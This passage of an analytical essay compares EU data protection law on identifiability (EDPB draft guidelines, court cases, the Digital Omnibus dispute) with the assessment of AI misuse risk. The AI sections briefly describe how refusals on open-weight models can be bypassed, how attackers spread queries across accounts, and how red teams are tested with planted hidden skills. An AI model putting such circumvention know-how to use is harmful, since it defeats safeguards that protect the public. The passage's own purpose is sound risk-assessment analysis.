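The EDPB cautions companies against relying on the argument that a recipient has no reason to identify anyone. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and a recipient may identify someone by accident or because outside circumstances force it to.

The draft does, though, tell assessors to consider how far the value of the identified data would justify the cost and effort of identifying people, and what risks the recipient would run. If it would cost €2,000 to identify 50,000 people and an advertiser would pay ten cents for each name, the expense is no real obstacle, even if the data reveal nothing more sensitive than a hobby. The caution therefore rules out relying on a company's assurance that its partner isn't interested, but it allows evidence of what the partner would gain.

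Illegality raises a similar difficulty. The Court has held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality because the law prohibits it. The EDPB reads this as a presumption that people obey the law, which evidence can rebut. Such evidence might show that:

- nobody effectively enforces the prohibition;
- breaking the law would pay;
- the data are poorly protected against illegal access;
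- people have broken the same rule in comparable situations.

The EDPB points out that the Court's cases concerned actors whom the law actually restrained. This is a sensible way to apply the words "in reality", since a prohibition is more likely to restrain a German ministry than a criminal gang abroad. But the Court has not yet ruled on a case in which the likely identifier was a criminal, and it might take a narrower view. Contracts give weaker protection than laws. A clause that forbids a recipient to identify anyone can supplement technical safeguards, but the parties may change or ignore it.

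The law can also add to an actor's means, as it did in *Breyer*. If a statute lets an organisation demand the missing details from someone else, the EDPB treats that as a means reasonably likely to be used.

These judgements can change. The EDPB expects identification to become easier as techniques improve and more data become available, and thinks AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost further. It recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. If the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data become personal again.

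### The contextual and simplified approaches

The draft offers two ways to carry out the assessment. Under the contextual approach, the organisation examines each relevant entity's means separately. Under the simplified approach, the organisation ignores differences between entities and asks whether the data could be linked to a person if the necessary information and resources were available.

One of the EDPB's examples shows how the simplified and contextual approaches differ. A company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, five of whom form a product team whose salaries total €480,000. Anyone who has both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. Under the simplified approach, the published total fails because someone could combine it with the report. Under the contextual approach, it fails for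 staff who can read the report but not for outsiders who have no way to get it.

| Approach | Likely error | How it could happen here |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Treating personal data as anonymous | The company doesn't know that someone has leaked the report |
| Simplified | Treating anonymous data as personal | Nobody outside a small, trusted group could ever obtain the report |

The EDPB calls the first kind of error a false positive and the second a false negative. A false positive is worse for the engineer, who loses the law's protection. A false negative mostly harms people who could have made good use of the data, such as researchers, and creates unnecessary compliance work for the company.

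The simplified approach resembles the absolute reading, but the EDPB says it is not an alternative legal standard. A company can use it to show that data are anonymous, because data that pass this stricter test also pass the legal one, but a complainant can't prove that data are personal just by showing that they fail it. The EDPB suggests that organisations may want to start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one only if they find a possible method of identification.

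Another example shows how much the contextual approach can change the result. A research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses with their sex, year of birth and part of their postcode. Someone who knew these three details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could link the record to other information. The institute accepts that hackers might eventually steal the table, but they wouldn't know who was in it. Friends and relatives might know, but the institute considers it extremely unlikely that the table would reach them. It concludes that no relevant entity would have both the table and the necessary knowledge.

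This reasoning is plausible if the stolen data stays private. It is less convincing if the thief publishes the table, because a patient's neighbours could then download it. A hacker might also learn from a patient's social media posts that she took part. The institute's conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about where stolen data will go, and the contextual approach makes that kind of judgement easy to get wrong.

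### A media company with outdated security

In the EDPB's fullest example of criminals as relevant entities, a media company wants to share information with a local public authority. The company plans to alter the information so that nobody can identify the people in it without certain privileged details, which only the company has. It wants to keep those details on its own servers, whose security is becoming outdated.

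The company first considers the authority, which could identify people only by getting into the company's servers. The law prohibits this and the authority obeys the law, so the risk of identification is insignificant and the information is anonymous for the authority.

The company then considers criminals who might intercept the information on its way to the authority. Some operate outside the EU and don't feel bound by its laws, and hackers have already broken into this company and others like it. Someone able to intercept the file could probably also get into the servers and combine the file with the data there. The information is therefore not anonymous for these criminals. The company decides to improve its security before testing the information again.

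Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a criminal intercepts the file and a 30% chance that this criminal can also break into the old servers. The chance of identification is then 3%. If the upgrade cuts the chance of a break-in to 0.5%, the chance of identification falls to 0.05%. The verdict could change even though the file stayed the same, because the criminals would have lost one of their means.

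The example also shows a limit of the legal test, which does not measure how much harm the company adds by sharing the file. A criminal who gets into the servers might find the original records there, in which case the shared file would add little to the harm. Under the test, the people in the file would still count as identifiable if the criminal could identify them from it.

### The UK's motivated intruder

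The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long recommended a simpler test, in which an organisation imagines a "motivated intruder" who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify a person in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know something useful. The basic form of the test does not assume that the intruder has specialist skills such as hacking, or will commit crimes.

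| Attribute | Motivated intruder (UK) | Relevant entities (EDPB draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Assumed | Lack of motive is a weak defence, but likely gains and risks count |
| Prior knowledge | None | Whatever each entity knows or could find out |
| Skill | Competent, not specialist | Each entity's own, plus any help it could get |
| Crime | Not assumed | Counts if evidence shows that the law is no barrier |

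The UK test is easier to carry out, because an organisation can ask a capable employee to play the intruder for a few days. It also avoids arguments about whether anyone would try to identify people, since it assumes a motive. Its main weakness is that the intruder profile leaves out some of the people most able to identify someone. The media company's file would probably pass the basic test, because the intruder wouldn't break into the servers. An ex-husband who already knows half of what a file contains could also identify someone more easily than a stranger could.

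In other cases the UK test is at least as demanding. The intruder would probably have identified the researcher in *OC v Commission*, using much the same methods as a journalist. The intruder also already has the data and may question people, so the research institute would have to consider whether a neighbour might reveal that a patient had taken part.

### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a relative approach into the GDPR itself, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data would not necessarily have counted as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. Under the Commission's wording, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the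 person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would also not become personal for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

The first of these rules is close to what the Court held about Deloitte, but the second is harder to reconcile with *Scania*. For example, a data broker might be unable to identify the people behind a list of device codes but sell the list to advertisers who can. Under *Scania*, the codes are personal data for the advertisers and, indirectly, for the broker. Under the Commission's wording, the broker could argue that the codes aren't personal data for it merely because its customers can identify people from them. Defenders of the proposal could reply that a "potential" recipient differs from one who actually gets the data, but the broker would still have an argument that it lacks today.

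The proposal would also have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both changes in a joint opinion. According to *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the two bodies wanted the definition to state what personal data is rather than what it is not. They also argued that the Commission should not take decisions that directly affect the scope of data protection law.

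The proposal also had supporters. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* (2026), by the German law firm Noerr, calls the relative understanding of identifiability the right approach in principle. In February 2026, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the new definition. The Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), a group from eleven member states, protested that this would undermine one of the package's most important simplifications. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

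The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they would keep the current definition of personal data but add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) on the German site netzpolitik.org.

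In press coverage, Rijo (2026) calls the result a relative definition in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, while White emphasises that the existing definition survives. Both can be fair, because the Court already reads the existing definition as partly relative. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) includes an earlier draft under which the EDPB would be asked to clarify when pseudonymised data may no longer be personal "for certain entities", which makes sense only if the answer can vary between entities. The larger change from the Commission's plan may be who works out the details. Rudl reports that the governments want the EDPB to provide technical and legal guidance on pseudonymisation and anonymisation.

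The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027, after which it and the governments can begin negotiating a final text. Until they agree on one, the GDPR's current definition applies as the Court interprets it.

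## How far the data protection test carries over to AI risk

Data protection and AI risk already overlap where people can sometimes extract personal data from an AI model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' letters and offers it to other hospitals. The model's file holds only numbers, but the right prompt might produce a passage about a particular patient. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked whether models trained on personal data always count as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that they do not always, and that regulators must examine each model and the people who could gain access to it.

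Some models fail by design, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice. For other models, regulators consider two likelihoods:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. A safeguard can reduce one without changing the other. If the hospital's model refuses questions about named patients, an ordinary user will learn less from it, but the refusals may not stop someone who can inspect the weights. Refusals in open-weight models have the same weakness against people who want dangerous help.

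The developer also has to consider people who were never supposed to have the model. The EDPB tells regulators to check whether the developer has assessed "unintended third parties" and the possible disclosure of the model. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one, which is open to "an unknown number of people with an unknown range of methods".

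Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, considers this wider scope particularly important because the EU court's earlier judgments seemed to look only at expected uses of the data. She wants assessors to include any "situationally relevant attacker", whose capabilities, motivations and resources fit the particular data and where an organisation keeps it. This resembles a named-actor rule in which the circumstances determine the actor.

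The opinion came out almost nine months before the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, which Chiara (2025) reads as confirming the relative approach. After that judgment, the same model could be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for a customer abroad. The hospital still has the letters, so it might recognise a patient from a fragment that would mean nothing to anyone else.

The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines apply the same relative test to AI models. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft doesn't specify whether the test applies to a model's weights or its answers. A company would need to know this when deciding whether to sell copies of a model or only access to it.

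### The legal method in three steps

Biosecurity researchers have borrowed some of the tools that protect personal data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) sort new pathogen data into five levels according to the dangerous abilities that an AI model could learn from it. They propose leaving most biological data open and keeping the most hazardous in trusted research environments, where scientists run their code on the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records.

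Statistical agencies also restrict access more tightly as data becomes more detailed. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) describes public files, slightly more detailed files for registered users, and secure enclaves for the most detailed data. *Beyond Release* (2025) mentions the Five Safes framework in discussing which outsiders should get access to AI systems. EBRC (2026), a US engineering biology consortium, warns that combining individually harmless records might let someone identify patients or reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics, and recommends managed access to prevent both.

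These proposals are about controlling access, and none of them adopts the legal test of whose means count. No published work appears to apply that test to dangerous capabilities or to argue against doing so. The comparison made here therefore has no regulator or court behind it. As a method for AI models, the test has three steps:

1. **Access:** Work out who could get the model, including thieves and anyone to whom a recipient might pass it.
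2. **Means:** Work out what each of them could do with it, counting any help they could hire, buy or download.
3. **Success:** Estimate how likely it is that every step towards the harm would succeed.

The model fails if the likelihood is more than insignificant for any relevant actor. In the symbols used earlier for the four rules, q(a) is the chance that a class of actor gets the model and s₁(a) is the chance that it then succeeds, so the verdict depends on:

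the highest value of q × s₁ among all relevant actors

If everyone has the model, q is 1 for every class, so only the highest s₁ matters, which is the worst-case rule in its final-ability form. If few people can get the model, a very capable actor outside that group has a q close to zero and hardly affects the verdict.

### Four forms of access

Suppose an amateur who gets hold of a model without safeguards has a 1% chance of completing an attack, and a trained criminal group has a 20% chance. These figures and the others below are invented.

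| Form of access | Amateur gets the unguarded model | Amateur succeeds | Group gets the unguarded model | Group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with safeguards | 2% | 0.02% | 25% | 5% |
| Shared with vetted partners | 0.1% | 0.001% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Published weights | 100% | 1% | 100% | 20% |
| Stolen by someone else, who may leak it | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 2% |

If "insignificant" meant below 0.5%, the hosted model would be safe with respect to the amateur but not the group. The model shared with partners would be safe with respect to both, and the published model would be safe with respect to neither.

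For a hosted model, the developer can reduce customers' means by limiting what they may ask and how often. Brännvall and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, so a test may need to allow more queries than one customer can make. The developer also can't take back answers it has already given, so an attacker who copied a plan can still use it after the developer closes the account.

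For vetted partners, the answer depends on whether they get an account or a copy of the weights, because a partner who keeps a copy may gain new means later. If a partner is likely to pass the model on, the recipient's means count too. The table omits the partners' staff, who already have access and may be more capable than the criminal group. Whether the staff should count depends on how the method treats intent.

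Once the weights are public, the first step no longer excludes anyone. For a release that anyone may obtain, Brännvall and colleagues consider the natural choice to be the simplified approach, which ignores differences between recipients. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates two arguments for deploying a model. One is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and the other is that safeguards control it. A developer who publishes the weights has to rely mostly on the first argument. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that safeguards on open weights still offer some protection against unsophisticated actors, but under the second step this protection matters little if those actors can download an altered copy.

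The legal method would change company practice most in cases of theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of weights and the safeguards on deployed models as separate components. The legal method treats the thief and the eventual misuser as parts of one chain, so a company would have to estimate the chance of a leak before any theft took place. If a thief posted the weights online, the fourth row of the table would become the same as the third.

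### Proof and testing

The third step is easier for privacy than for misuse because privacy researchers can sometimes prove a limit on what any attacker could learn. Their main method, differential privacy, usually adds random noise so that one person's data can change the result only slightly. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows how the method works and has every record except the target's, so a limit that holds for this attacker also holds for weaker ones.

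In the simplest version, seeing the result can multiply the odds that someone's record was in the data by at most e^ε, where ε is a number that sets the limit. If ε is 0.1, an attacker who began 50% sure that a patient's record was there could become at most 52.5% sure. The guarantee makes a model less precise, and developers of large models often have to choose a looser limit. But the guarantee doesn't depend on guessing who will attack.

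Nobody has a comparable guarantee for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it used a specialist team's results to represent what a novice could do, but those results came from tests, and a better team might exceed them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that restricting the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would make open release less worrying. That would reduce attackers' means but would not mathematically limit what they could achieve.

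Without such proof, privacy researchers face much the same problem as AI evaluators, because a failed attack may mean only that the attack was weak. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the test examines 1,000 records, it will likely flag one even when the model has leaked nothing, so it could miss a leak that affects several people.

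They want researchers to measure this limit in advance by trying the test on cases with known answers. Some researchers already insert marked records into training data and count how many an attack finds. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could do something similar by training a harmless skill into a model, hiding it behind refusals, and checking whether a red team recovers it. If the team missed the planted skill, its failure to find a real danger would be much less reassuring.

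The burden of proof carries over well. Stalla-Bourdillon explains that in a 2023 case about the French health website Doctissimo, it was not enough for the company to claim that nobody had demonstrated a risk of identification. The EDPB similarly says that a company may breach its duties if a regulator can't confirm from its documents that its protections for an AI model work. An AI developer that reports "no significant uplift" from a small trial is also relying on the fact that no danger has been demonstrated. Under the data protection approach, the developer would have to show that the trial could have detected one.

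### Yes-or-no status and degrees of danger

Data protection law's duties apply to a given holder only if the data are personal rather than anonymous for that holder, whereas misuse risk has degrees. CSIS treats a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle to harm, and as significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

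The contrast is weaker than it first appears. Data protection law sets a cut-off on the likelihood of identification, much as a capability threshold sets one on a range of abilities. But companies can set several thresholds and add stronger safeguards at each one. A data protection regulator can demand better protection for sensitive personal data, but it cannot use the GDPR to require light precautions for anonymous data.

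The law's treatment of mixed datasets is a useful comparison for models that are dangerous in only one field. The EDPB says that if one person in a dataset is identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal unless the holder treats the parts separately. A developer who hosts a model can often separate its abilities, for example by blocking questions about virology and answering those about history. Anyone who downloads the weights gets all the model's abilities, so the decision to publish the weights should be based on the most dangerous one.

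### Small chances of very large harms

Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *A critical assessment of EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, acknowledges complaints that the EDPB was vague but thinks it was trying to strike a balance. Any threshold regulators eventually set for an "insignificant" chance of identification would probably be too high for mass-casualty weapons. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a stranger identifies a patient may be tolerable, but the same chance of an epidemic that kills millions is not.

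One way to adapt the standard is to divide the harm that society will tolerate by the harm that one success would cause:

highest acceptable yearly chance = tolerable expected deaths per year ÷ deaths per attack

If a government would tolerate one expected death a year from a model, it could accept at most a 0.1% annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a 0.00001% chance, or one in ten million, of an attack that kills ten million. No current test of a model could show that the chance is that low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* asks developers to show that misuse risk is "tolerably low". That standard is no more exact, but it can at least vary with the size of the harm.

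The identifiability test itself gives little weight to the severity of harm. Stalla-Bourdillon mentions critics who consider identifiability a poor substitute for harm. She also sees signs that the EU court adjusts the test when it expects companies to profile people, which can seriously affect them. In *IAB Europe* (2024), the court treated a record of someone's consent choices as personal data because a company could combine it with an IP address, without considering whether the company could also get a name. A test for dangerous capabilities would still need to adjust for severity much more explicitly.

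Assessing each actor separately also misses the combined risk from many actors, which the weighted sum would include. The amateur in the table passes the test easily with the hosted model, but if 10,000 amateurs each tried once, two would succeed on average.

### Intent

The EDPB's caution about motive applies only partly to AI risk, because a threat assessment normally starts with who wants to cause harm. Motives are just as hard to prove when the danger is a weapon, but the EDPB's concern about accidental identification doesn't apply to misuse, which is deliberate by definition.

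Motive is also rarer for weapons. Many ordinary companies would profit from knowing who is behind a list of device codes, but very few people want to start an epidemic. Ignoring motive therefore overstates the danger of a weapon far more than it overstates the chance of identification. If only means counted, a developer could hardly let a hospital's virologists use a powerful biology model, because they are among the people most able to misuse it.

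Data protection law presumes that people obey the law unless evidence suggests otherwise, so it would avoid this result without examining the virologists' motives. The anthrax letters blamed on a US government scientist would be a reason to consider rogue employees but would hardly justify treating every virologist as a likely attacker. The presumption is much weaker for published weights, which also reach people the law doesn't restrain.

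Data protection experts don't agree on how to treat intent either. Stalla-Bourdillon includes motivations in her description of an attacker, while the UK regulator assumes a motive. Assuming a motive is sensible for working out what an attacker could do with a model, but to decide how much risk to accept, a developer still has to estimate how many such attackers there are.

### What is already available

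The EDPB's rule on inferences partly resembles the idea of marginal risk. A company can learn something about a person from a dataset that isn't about that person. In one EDPB example, someone reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. The guess about Connor is personal data, but the general statement is not, because it describes the whole population.

To separate the two in harder cases, the EDPB suggests comparing a dataset or model with a second version made without the person's records. Suppose national statistics let a stranger guess a patient's diagnosis correctly 10% of the time. A model trained on other patients' letters raises this to 40%, and adding her letters to the training data raises it to 95%. Only the last 55 percentage points depend on her letters. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) similarly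 describes the assessment as being about what a release reveals about someone beyond a baseline. Measuring uplift involves the same kind of subtraction.

The EDPB's baseline, however, leaves out one person's records and keeps everything else, while the baseline for marginal risk leaves out the new model and keeps whatever attackers already have. Public information can therefore raise the risk in one assessment and lower it in the other. If a newspaper has printed a patient's year of birth and postcode, publishing a hospital's table is more dangerous because the table is easier to link to her. If a rival has published an equally capable AI model, the new model adds less danger.

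The newspaper adds missing information, whereas the rival model is a replacement. A good assessment of misuse should count both, since an attacker can use a new model to complete an attack that existing tools only let them begin. Under data protection law, the existence of a replacement makes little difference. If somebody has already leaked a table that identifies patients, a second copy is still personal data.

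A developer who applied the legal method unchanged would therefore withhold a dangerous model even if an identical one were free to download. But the developer would avoid baseline drift, in which earlier releases make the next one look safer.
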